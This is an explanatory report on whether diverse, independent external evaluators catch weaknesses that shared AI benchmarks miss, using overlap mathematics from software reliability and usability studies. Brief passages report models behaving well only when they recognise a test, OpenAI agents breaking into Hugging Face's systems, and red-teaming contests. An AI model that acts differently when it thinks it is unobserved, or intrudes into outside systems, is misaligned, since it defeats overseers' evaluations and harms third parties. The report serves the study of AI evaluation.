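# Independent and Diverse Evaluators as a Check on the Blind Spots of Shared AI Benchmarks

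## Shared benchmarks, their blind spots and who tests AI models

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare models. A typical benchmark has hundreds or thousands of questions with reference answers and produces a single score, such as the percentage a model got right. Companies publish these scores when they release a model. Because developers run many of the same benchmarks, a weakness that those benchmarks can't detect may go unnoticed in all their models.

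One proposed remedy is for outside bodies to test the models too, using their own methods. Developers themselves endorse the idea. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists among the benefits of outside assessments that they "protect against blind spots". The evidence on whether they do is scattered and uneven.

### How one test can hide the same weakness everywhere

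*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It defines a benchmark as test datasets plus metrics that a research community typically chooses "as a shared framework for comparing AI models". *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) explains that if every model faces the same test under the same conditions, a difference in scores must come from the models. But a score holds only for one particular collection of test items, so nobody can safely infer from it how a model behaves elsewhere.

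Suppose that five developers train their models to refuse requests for help with crimes, and that all five measure refusal with the same benchmark of 500 harmful requests in English. Each model refuses at least 490 of them, but complies with 200 when the same requests are made in Swahili. The benchmark cannot reveal this fault, however often anyone runs it, because it tests only English. Comparing the models' scores does not help either, because no model scores much worse than the others. A developer who trains to raise the score will also focus on English, since improvements in Swahili would not affect it.

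A test has a blind spot when it cannot show a real weakness in a model, and the blind spot is shared when the tests in common use all miss that weakness. "Weakness" here includes hidden abilities, such as a model's ability to break into computer networks when test results suggest that it cannot.

Adding benchmarks does not necessarily fix the problem, because a second refusal test may also be in English. The number of benchmarks has grown fast. In a survey cited by Eriksson and colleagues, Röttger and colleagues found that about 46% of the relevant safety benchmarks dated from 2023 alone. But Eriksson and colleagues observe that many, if not most, articles proposing new benchmarks do not examine the assumptions underlying benchmark testing.

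Real tests have had problems similar to the one in the invented case. Standard tests of AI agents (models that work through a task on their own, using software tools) limit how much computing power the agent may use. The UK government's AI Security Institute raised the limit and found that measured capability changed, as did the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve. Anyone who can give an agent more computing power than the testers did may therefore have a more capable agent than the published scores suggest. Tests have also shared assumptions about format. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user would.

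Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. This is good evidence that blind spots exist, but not that outside evaluators find them, since OpenAI found these through its own use of the model.

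### More evaluators, independent evaluators and different methods

The Swahili case shows that the number of evaluators, their independence and the variety of their methods are separate things, though people who call for outside testing tend to treat them as one.

An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests its model. Adding more external evaluators helps very little if they all run the same fixed items. If ten of them each run the 500 English requests, they will all report the same excellent score. An evaluator's miss rate is the chance that it fails to find a weakness that is there, and for the Swahili fault all ten have a miss rate of 100%. Across a whole range of faults, evaluators who share a test will miss the same ones more often than they would by chance, a pattern called "correlated misses". More evaluators do help where finding a fault is partly luck,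 as in an open-ended search.

Independence guards against a different problem, developers inflating their scores or hiding awkward results. An independent evaluator is an external evaluator free to choose its methods, interpret its results and publish them without undue influence from the developer, so it will expose such misreporting. But it will still miss the Swahili fault if it chooses to run the English requests.

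A contractor paid by the developer will find the fault in an afternoon if they have the requests translated. This is an example of method diversity, which means differences in how evaluators test (tasks, access, tools, scoring), as distinct from how many evaluators there are. But the contractor may not be free to disclose the fault, so the public still needs evaluators who are independent of the developer to hear of it.

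The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes a related distinction. "Confirmation" means re-running the developer's own tests, reviewing their design, or checking whether the conclusions follow. "Robustness" means that the assessor applies its own methods. (A further function, "supplementation", lends the developer expertise or extra staff.) Re-running the tests can uncover coding errors, biased scoring or a surprising sensitivity to the wording of a prompt, but it would not uncover the Swahili fault. A design review might, because a reviewer looking for gaps in coverage could notice that all 500 requests are in English. So the distinction between confirming and testing afresh is less sharp than it looks, and an evaluator who only reads documents can sometimes find a blind spot that re-running the tests would miss.

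Methods can differ in many ways. Burden and colleagues distinguish tests with a fixed list of tasks, tests that adapt to the model's earlier answers, and sessions in which a person probes the model in real time. Evaluators may report an average or look for the worst case. They may compare answers with a known solution or score them against a rubric, sometimes using an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. Methods also differ in elicitation, the work of prompting and equipping a model so that a test shows what it can do. One elicitation choice, the limit on computing power, changes the result even when the tasks stay the same.

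Evaluators also differ in how much access they have. Black-box access gives an evaluator only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access adds all of them, including the weights (the numbers the model has learned). Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, logs, documents and staff.

Evaluators can be independent to different degrees. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, described its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as an "independent external evaluation". It also disclosed that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR used its own suite of tasks, so it was free to choose its methods but not fully free to publish. By the definition above, it was an external evaluator but only partly independent.

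Later arrangements vary. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in six METR staff as embedded evaluators, meaning external evaluators who work temporarily inside the developer's offices or systems. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's analyses but can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. When OpenAI named four outside assessors the next month, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases the company approves the assessing teams' members and can choose which staff they speak to.

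### The bodies that do the testing

Government institutes have state backing and usually work by agreement with developers. The AI Security Institute, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release to assess, for example, whether they can help with cyber attacks, how strong their safeguards are and how well they can act autonomously. It also provides its evaluation software, Inspect, for free.

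Its American counterpart was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now titles the center's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Space.com reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. The center concentrates on what it calls demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its agreements with developers are voluntary. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, according to ExecutiveGov, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers frequently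 supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards. Ordinary users don't have access to such models, so these evaluations differ in method from tests of the public versions.

Among the nonprofits, METR has mostly measured what agents can do on a computer, and has more recently studied whether they might act in ways no human intended. It takes no money from AI companies, though it uses their models for free. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own post-training evaluations of alignment, meaning whether a model does as its developers intend. Apollo Research, which specialises in scheming (a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend), should no longer be counted as a nonprofit, though it often appears in lists of them. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor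 to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and that it was setting up a team to build products for monitoring agents.

Academic groups tend to study models that are already public and to work on testing methods. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026), develops and tests a framework for outside assessors to examine both how an organisation designs and deploys a system and what the system then does. The Cambridge group that produced the survey by Burden and colleagues is another example.

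Other people attack models for money, prizes or sport. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for ways to make a system fail or misbehave. Institutes and developers do it too, but bounties and public contests open it to outsiders. A bounty is a payment for each qualifying flaw an outsider reports. Public contests include the one at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023 and those that the company Gray Swan runs online. Bounties and contests are attractive because they bring in a variety of attackers. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that even expert teams may miss new ways of breaking a model, and that the most dangerous ones may surface only after release, when many kinds of adversaries try to break it.

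Commercial firms do similar work for a fee or as part of a wider business. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, studies the internal workings of models during training. The consulting firm Accenture has embedded evaluators at Anthropic while another part of its business promotes Anthropic's tools to companies. NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that neither firm's press releases mentioned this conflict of interest.

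Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that the field of independent AI evaluators consists of a few dozen organisations globally. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers of its o3 model, and METR and Apollo tested for the company again in 2026. The UK institute helps fund METR, and several of the institute's leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) notes that some evaluators have also been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with AI risk.

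This is a reason to watch for convergence, where evaluators come to use the same methods, tools or assumptions, though it doesn't show that their work is biased. Some convergence is deliberate. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union that wants shared ways of measuring advanced AI.

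### What would count as success

An outside evaluator does what its advocates hope for when it finds a confirmed weakness that the common benchmarks missed, and finds it because it differs from earlier evaluators. To confirm the weakness, someone has to reproduce it and rule out a bug in the test or a mistake by the LLM judge. The model must also have been tested on the common benchmarks, with no hint of the weakness in the results.

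It is harder to show that an evaluator found a fault because it used a different method. An evaluator with three more months, or a later version of the model, might have found the fault with the old method. In the Swahili case, one can check this by running the English requests again with the same time and money. If they still reveal no fault, but translating them with nothing else changed does, the method made the difference.

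A unique finding is a confirmed weakness that only one of several evaluators reports. It falls short of this standard because the others may have missed the weakness by chance, or found it but signed a contract that prevented them from reporting it. The UK institute's work on computing limits comes closer, since changing one feature of the test changed the result.

Nobody knows how many weaknesses a model has, so nobody can calculate the share that an evaluation misses. If one evaluator confirms ten faults and another, using different methods, finds one more, the model might have only those eleven faults, or it might have two hundred, including 189 that both methods missed.

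A result that shows no problems is even harder to interpret, because the evaluator may have run out of time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more.

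Some blind spots may also be common to all evaluators. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, warns that models are becoming so aware of their situation that testers are losing the ability to evaluate them when the models believe nobody is watching. If models behave well whenever they recognise a test, evaluators using different but recognisable tests will all reach the same wrong conclusion about how the models behave unobserved.

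Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument about timing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests of the final checkpoint, the version about to go on sale, could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. Its reasoning is still sound, because evaluators who all receive only the final version will all miss problems that can't be detected in that version.

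### The kinds of evidence

Researchers can use probability models to calculate how much a second tester adds, but they first need its miss rate and how far its misses overlap with the first tester's. Experiments can measure both by planting known flaws and recording which ones each tester finds, since the total number of planted flaws is known. However, planted flaws may not resemble natural ones, and results from other fields may not carry over to AI. Statistical studies of benchmarks examine whether scores on many tests rise and fall together. They can show that a dozen benchmarks measure much the same thing, but not what all of them leave out.

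Joint tests, in which several evaluators examine the same model, show how many findings overlap and how many are unique, but only among the weaknesses that somebody found. Case reports by single evaluators establish that a particular finding occurred. However, they are a filtered sample, because contracts and editorial choices determine what is published, and their results may depend on judgement. METR, for example, warned that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's runs. Contests and bounties bring in far more people to look for weaknesses, but those people look for the kinds that earn prize money.

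Contracts, conflict-of-interest disclosures and accounts record who paid, how long the testers had and what they could see. These records can explain why testers missed a problem, but they don't show that testers found one. Even when testers report a true and novel finding, the developer can release the model unchanged. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* uses public evidence to examine how companies respond to findings.

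## When a second tester finds what the first missed, in theory

The mathematics of overlapping testers comes from software engineering. In the 1980s, engineers who wanted extremely reliable programs for uses such as flight control considered having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking the majority result. If the versions failed independently, a few fairly reliable programs could be combined into a much more reliable system. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why such independence could not be expected, even if the teams never spoke to each other. Later researchers applied the same reasoning to people who look for faults in a single program, which is closer to what evaluators of AI models do.

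### Two testers of the same kind

Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses and a large pool of testers all work in the same way, say by writing hostile prompts in English. Let θ(x) be the chance that a tester picked from this pool misses weakness x. Suppose θ is 0.1 for 50 easy weaknesses and 0.7 for 50 hard ones. The average of θ over all the weaknesses, written E[θ], is 0.4, so a single tester misses 40 of them on average.

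A second tester from the same pool now examines the model without seeing the first one's results. The 40 weaknesses the first tester missed are no longer an even mixture; on average, five are easy and 35 are hard. The second tester misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, or 0.5 plus 24.5, so 25 weaknesses remain. If the two testers' misses were independent, both would miss only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of all the weaknesses.

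The general result is short. For any one weakness x, two testers who work separately both miss it with probability θ(x) × θ(x). The average of this over all the weaknesses is E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much the difficulty differs from one weakness to another, is by definition E[θ²] minus (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

In the example, 0.25 = 0.16 + 0.09. Independent misses would give 0.16, and the 0.09 is the variance added by uneven difficulty. Variance cannot be negative, so two testers of the same kind never do better on average than independence would predict, and they match it only if every weakness is equally hard to find.

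Testers who never communicate can still have correlated misses. Eckhardt and Lee offer a comparison with coins. Two similar coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. The two conditions are equally likely, and the same one applies to both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time, slightly more than the 25% that independence would give. Neither coin affects the other, but seeing one land tails makes it more likely that the condition favours tails. Similarly, a competent tester missing a weakness suggests that the weakness is hard to find. In the 100-weakness example, learning that the first tester missed a weakness raises the second tester's chance of missing it from 40% to 62.5%.

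Eckhardt and Lee also warn that a low failure rate doesn't imply independence, since the penalty depends on the variance. In their example, each program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. A majority-vote system that fails less than once in a billion inputs would need five versions if failures were independent, and 17 with the spread of difficulty they assumed. They had no data on the true spread, so the 17 is only an illustration, but Knight and Leveson firmly rejected independence in an experiment the following year.

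Each additional tester of the same kind finds fewer new weaknesses. In the example, one tester leaves 40 weaknesses, two leave 25, three leave about 17, four leave 12 and five leave 8.4. If the testers' misses were independent, five testers would leave only one. Nearly all of the remaining 8.4 are hard to find, because five testers almost never all miss an easy weakness.

A blind spot, such as the Swahili fault, is the extreme case in which θ is 1, so multiplying θ by itself any number of times still gives 1.

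### Two testers of different kinds

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to teams that have to work in different ways. For example, a manager might require one team to use a different programming language. Problems that are hard for one team may then be easy for the other.

For testers, this means replacing θ with two functions. Let θA(x) be the chance that a tester of kind A misses weakness x, and θB(x) the chance that a tester of kind B does. One of each will both miss it with probability θA(x) × θB(x), and the average over all weaknesses is

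E[θA·θB] = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance Cov(θA, θB) is positive if weaknesses that are hard for A to find tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easier for B. Because it can be negative, two different testers can both miss the same weakness less often than they would if their misses were independent.

Suppose B has the opposite strengths to A, missing 70% of the weaknesses that A finds easy and 10% of those that A finds hard. Overall, B does no better than A, since it also misses 40 out of 100. But the chance that both miss any given weakness is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so an A and a B together miss only seven of the 100. The table gives the share of weaknesses that various panels miss.

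| Panel | If misses were independent | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| One A | 40% | 40% |
| Two A | 16% | 25% |
| One A and one B | 16% | 7% |
| Five A | 1.0% | 8.4% |
| Four A and one B | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Three A and two B | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Replacing just one of five similar testers with a B removes most of the remaining misses.

Real testers may not have anything close to exactly opposite strengths. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, thought a negative covariance unlikely for physical components such as pumps. He also pointed out that using a single type is the worst case, other things being equal, so a mixture can help even if the covariance is positive. Suppose that B misses 30% of A's easy weaknesses and 50% of its hard ones. Both kinds now miss more of the hard weaknesses than the easy ones, though the gap is smaller for B. An A and a B together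 miss 19%, which is worse than if their misses were independent but better than the 25% for two As.

The example also suggests that a tester's overall score is a poor guide to what they would add as a second tester. The first A leaves 35 hard weaknesses and five easy ones, so the second tester's skill on the hard ones counts seven times as much as their skill on the easy ones. A tester who misses half of each kind is worse than A on average, yet would leave 20 weaknesses where another A would leave 25.

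A second tester must be effective as well as different from the first. A tester who misses 90% of the weaknesses that are easy for A and 70% of those that are hard for A has a negative covariance with A, but finds so few that the pair still misses 29 weaknesses, more than two testers like A would miss together.

### Reading code and running it

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied both formulas to methods of finding faults. They proved that if two methods are equally good when used twice, using each once is better than using either one twice. The average of (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, and multiplying out the square shows that a mixed pair never leaves more faults than the average of the two same-kind pairs. If there are more than two methods and all are equally good in this sense, the best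 plan is to spread the effort as evenly as possible.

They tested the idea on data from an earlier experiment with railway signalling software. Psychologists had planted eight faults in each of two simulated programs, drawn from faults they had seen at real contractors. Computer science students then looked for the faults, 27 by reading the code and 36 by running it. Some faults were far easier to find by one method than by the other. For example, 15% of the students who read the code missed a particular fault in the second program, compared with 94% of those who ran it.

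For that program, the formulas predict that two readers would miss 25.3% of the faults, two people running the code would miss 32.9%, and one of each would miss 17.9%. Under independence, the mixed pair would miss 21.7%, so the covariance was negative. In the first program, the covariance was slightly positive and the mixed pair would miss 19.9%, still fewer than two readers (23.5%) or two people running the code (28.2%).

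This is encouraging, but the researchers calculated the results for pairs from individual miss rates, assuming that partners would work separately, and nobody in the experiment worked in pairs. Each covariance is also based on only eight faults, and the students were not professional engineers.

Littlewood and colleagues then predicted how many faults testers would miss in a new program with a different mix of faults. They sorted the faults into two classes, according to whether the code used rules about a train's route over sections of track. People reading the code missed 70% of the route faults and 33% of the others, while people running it missed 29% and 55%. If half the faults in a new program were route faults, then based on the class averages, two people running the code would both miss 19.2% of the faults. A mixed pair would both miss 19.4%, so mixing would be slightly worse.

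But class averages ignore differences in difficulty within each class, and the paper notes that this makes repeated use of one method look too good. Repeating the calculation with the miss rates for individual faults gives 23.4% for two people running the code and 19.5% for the mixed pair, so the mixed pair still does better. Someone could easily make the same mistake with AI evaluators by recording only how well each did on "cyber" or "biology" and assuming that every weakness under that heading was equally hard to find.

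Counting weaknesses also treats trivial and serious ones alike. Littlewood and colleagues therefore give a second set of formulas that weights each fault by how often it makes the program fail. One can similarly weight AI weaknesses by the harm they might cause. If the hard weaknesses in the 100-weakness example account for 90% of the possible harm, two As leave 44% of the harm but only 25% of the weaknesses. An A and a B leave 7% of both.

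### Estimating how many weaknesses remain

In a real evaluation, nobody knows how many weaknesses there are. Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two samples. An ecologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them, puts them back and later makes a second catch. If half of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

If two testers find n1 and n2 weaknesses in a model, and m of those are found by both, then the first tester found a share m/n2 of the second tester's list. If the first tester found the same share of all the model's weaknesses, the total is n1·n2/m. A larger overlap therefore suggests that fewer weaknesses remain to be found.

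This works if the two testers' misses are independent, which they aren't in the example. Two As find 60 weaknesses each on average, with about 45 in common (40.5 easy and 4.5 hard). The estimated total is 60 × 60 / 45, or 80, but the true total is 100. Together they have found 75, so the estimate implies that 5 weaknesses remain when there are actually 25.

An A and a B also find 60 each but have only 27 in common, so the estimated total is 133. Together they have found 93, so 40 appear to remain, when only seven do. Anyone relying on the overlap would think the two As had nearly finished and the better pair still had many left to find.

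A positive covariance makes the estimate too low, and a negative one makes it too high. So if two testers use the same method, you can treat the estimate as a rough minimum, though chance may push it up or down when the numbers are small.

Even as a minimum, the estimate may be far too low. Suppose the model has another 50 weaknesses that neither tester could ever find, perhaps because they appear only when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. The true total is now 150, but n1, n2 and m are unchanged, so two As still give an estimate of 80. With three or more testers, statisticians can allow for some weaknesses being harder to find than others, but they still can't count those that none of the testers could have found.

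### The price in false alarms

Besides missing real weaknesses, testers can report ones that don't exist, for instance because of a bug in a test or an error by an LLM judge. Suppose that each of five testers has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a model. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

The figure stays at 5% if all five testers use the same faulty judge and always make the same mistake, but it rises to 25% if their mistakes never coincide. Diversity therefore has a drawback here, because testers with different tools can be wrong in more separate ways.

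The panel could ignore any finding that only one tester reports, but it would then discard many real findings along with false alarms. If the testers' mistakes are independent, the chance that two or more of the five raise a false alarm is only 2.3%, and they might not be reporting the same supposed weakness. Under this rule, though, five As would miss 26% of the weaknesses instead of 8.4%, and three As with two Bs would miss 4.2% instead of 0.2%.

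Requiring a majority is worse still. Five As would miss 42%, more than the 40% that one A misses alone. Most As overlook any given hard weakness, so polling more of them makes the majority more likely to overlook it. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in programs that vote. If more than half of the possible versions fail on some inputs, adding versions can make the system less reliable.

Asking a second tester to reproduce each reported weakness takes extra work, but it is usually better than discarding any weakness that only one tester found. Following a description of an attack is much easier than discovering the attack, so the second tester can confirm a true finding that they would have missed on their own.

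### Assumptions and missing measurements

The formulas assume that testers find or miss any particular weakness independently of one another. Evaluators who swap prompts or get the same briefing from the developer may break this assumption, and their misses will probably overlap more than the formulas predict. Breaking it can also help, because a second evaluator who knows where the first has looked can spend its time elsewhere.

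The results are also averages over testers picked at random from a pool. Developers choose their evaluators from a few dozen organisations, and a particular pair may do much better or worse than average.

Deciding what counts as one weakness is a harder problem. Littlewood and colleagues define a fault in a program as the set of inputs that stop causing failures once a programmer has fixed it. Weaknesses in AI models rarely fit such a neat definition. A trick that makes a model misbehave in 30 languages could count as one weakness or 30, and retraining might fix the problem in 20 of those languages but leave it in the other ten. The miss rates and the capture-recapture estimate both depend on how one counts weaknesses.

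None of the papers on these formulas measured the quantities needed to apply them to evaluators of AI models. Those quantities are each kind of evaluator's average miss rate, how much that rate varies between weaknesses, the covariance between the miss rates of different kinds, and the rate of false alarms. Until somebody measures them, there is no basis for replacing 0.1 and 0.7 with real numbers.

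The miss rate for each weakness would be hard to measure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, doubted that anyone could estimate θ for a new piece of software, because that would take many separately written versions. The 2000 paper was more optimistic about fault-finding, since many people can search the same program for planted faults. But the railway experiment had 63 people and only two methods. With just three AI evaluators of a given kind, the estimated miss rate for each weakness could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

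Even with plenty of data, it may be unclear whether an overlap is larger than it should be. A similar problem arises when comparing AI models' answers to the same questions. Earlier work had found that models agree more than expected from their accuracy alone. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the answers of 72 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, allowing some questions to be harder than others. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

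That could mean the models are less alike than people had thought, but Jo and colleagues also found that the result depends on which models are in the sample. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, these did not appear correlated, because any question they all got wrong just looked hard. The correlation emerged as they added models from other developers, some of which could answer those questions.

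A study of evaluators could go wrong in the same way. If all the evaluators wrote their prompts in English, the Swahili fault would look hard for anyone to find. The study would need an evaluator who tests in Swahili to show that the fault is easy to find.

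## Experiments and natural comparisons outside AI

Software and usability researchers gave the same task to many people working separately and counted how often they failed or succeeded in the same places. In crash and diesel emissions testing, a testing body ran a new kind of test on cars that had already done well on the standard one.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each student got 15 worked examples for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass a different set of 200 more tests, so that a shared set would not remove the same faults from every program.

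The researchers ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 127 such inputs, and fewer than one on which three or more programs failed. Three or more programs failed on 704 inputs, including two on which eight failed.

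Shared teaching doesn't explain this, because the common faults turned up at both universities. One Virginia program failed on 71 inputs, and two California programs failed on all of them too. About half the faults involved more than one program. Often the students had made mistakes in the same piece of mathematics. For instance, a program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them and checking whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student left out one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification for this fault or the other common ones. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, which is the assumption behind Eckhardt and Lee's model.

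Extra versions still reduced failures. A single program failed on about 700 of the million inputs on average. Three programs taking a majority vote failed on about 40, and would have failed on about one if their failures had been independent. The gap between one and 40 is a serious problem for aircraft systems, where regulators want no more than one failure in a billion hours, but the drop from 700 to 40 is useful when the aim is just to let fewer faults through.

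Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of multi-version programming, and his former students criticized the experiment for years. They said that its student programmers had followed a casual process, that its acceptance tests were inadequate and that its problem was too small. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 in their own latest study. In that study, six teams each used a different programming language, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

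Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that their critics counted the wrong thing, because two programs can fail on the same input through different faults. The UCLA group had not published the analysis needed to tell whether failures coincided. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ. Eckhardt and colleagues (1989), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, repeated the test for NASA with 20 programs, developed much as the critics recommended. According to the reply, that group included one of the critics, John Kelly, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

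Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, but the NASA result is hard for their critics to dismiss. The complaint about scale is stronger, because the programs were only a few hundred lines long and written by students, and Knight and Leveson accept that professionals might produce somewhat different results. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the level of reliability aircraft need. Cost has kept such studies rare, though that may be changing. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again now that language models can write them cheaply.

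The reply also mentions a study of eight programs by Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. Knight and Leveson think this makes sense because people who write the tests are likely to make the same mistakes as people who write the programs. If the same is true in AI, benchmark writers will tend to overlook what developers overlook.

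Knight and Leveson's own experiment could have had such a shared blind spot. If all 28 programs, including the one that supplied the reference answers, had contained the same fault, the million tests would not have revealed it. Knight and Leveson thought this very unlikely, and pointed out that such a fault would only strengthen their conclusion.

### Usability teams that find different problems

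Usability evaluators resemble AI evaluators more than programmers do, because they look for faults in a product that somebody else built, and nobody has a complete list of those faults. In 1998 Rolf Molich began the Comparative Usability Evaluations (CUE), a series in which professional teams separately examined the same product and reported the problems they found.

The reports had little in common. Sauro recounts in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* that in the first study, four teams evaluated a desktop calendar and listed 162 problems between them, only one of which appeared in all four reports. In the second, nine organisations evaluated Microsoft's Hotmail, and three-quarters of the problems appeared in only one report. In the fourth, CUE-4, 17 teams examined the booking website of the Hotel Pennsylvania in New York. Eight used expert review, in which a specialist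 inspects the site and predicts where people will struggle. The other nine watched users try to complete tasks.

The number of unique findings depends on how similar problems are counted. The organisers of CUE-4 counted 340 different problems, of which 205 (60%) were reported by only one team. In *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing*, Lauesen and Musgrove (2005) merged the same reports, about 600 in all, into 145 problems, of which 54 (37%) were unique. For example, they counted unreadable dark text on two different screens as one problem, because a careful developer who heard about one screen would fix both.

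Molich's critics also complained that he controlled too little, since most of the studies let teams choose their own methods, tasks and users. Sauro replies that this was partly intended, because teams choose differently in practice. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) removed most of that freedom by giving four evaluators the same videotapes of users at work, but nearly half of the problems were still reported by only one evaluator.

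| Study | Evaluators | Problems | Reported by only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUE-2, Hotmail | 9 organisations | 310 | 75% |
| CUE-4, hotel website, organisers' count | 17 teams | 340 | 60% |
| CUE-4, count by Lauesen and Musgrove | 17 teams | 145 | 37% |
| Jacobsen and colleagues | 4 people, same videotapes | 93 | 46% |

These percentages are hard to compare because they depend on the number of evaluators. Sauro therefore uses the overlap between pairs, which is the number of problems both evaluators reported divided by the number at least one of them reported. He collected 33 such results from the literature, and the median overlap was 27%. In the nine where evaluators had watched the same users, it was 59%. So evaluators differ partly because they look at different things, but they also notice different problems when looking at the same thing.

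It's much harder to say how many of the unique findings were real. If a user got stuck during a test, the problem is real at least in the sense that one person had it, but an expert reviewer only predicts that people will get stuck. In Lauesen and Musgrove's count, 34 of the 145 problems came only from the expert reviewers. These could be false alarms, or real problems that all the user tests missed.

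CUE-4's organisers classed 61 of the 205 unique findings (30%) as serious or critical. In the videotape study, 22% of the severe problems were unique, compared with 46% of all problems, so evaluators agree more about the worst faults. But they also disagree about which faults are the worst. In *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), 19 professionals analysed recorded sessions with five users. Of the problems that more than one of them reported, about a quarter were rated critical by one person and minor by another. In CUE-4, the expert reviewers reported 20 unique problems as task failures, while the user-testing teams reported 11. Lauesen and Musgrove suspect that the experts rated such problems more severely because experts find it hard to judge how badly an ordinary user will fare.

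A minority of the unique findings seem to have been both real and serious. The website's owner would still have missed dozens of apparently serious problems by hiring only one team.

The teams may have found different problems by chance, rather than because they were different kinds of team. If nine interchangeable teams each independently had a 6.5% chance of reporting any given problem, about 75% of the problems they reported would be reported by only one team, as in the Hotmail study. Together they would also miss 55% of all the problems. Real problems vary in how noticeable they are, so this isn't a model of what happened with Hotmail, but it shows how easily luck alone can produce a high share of unique problems.

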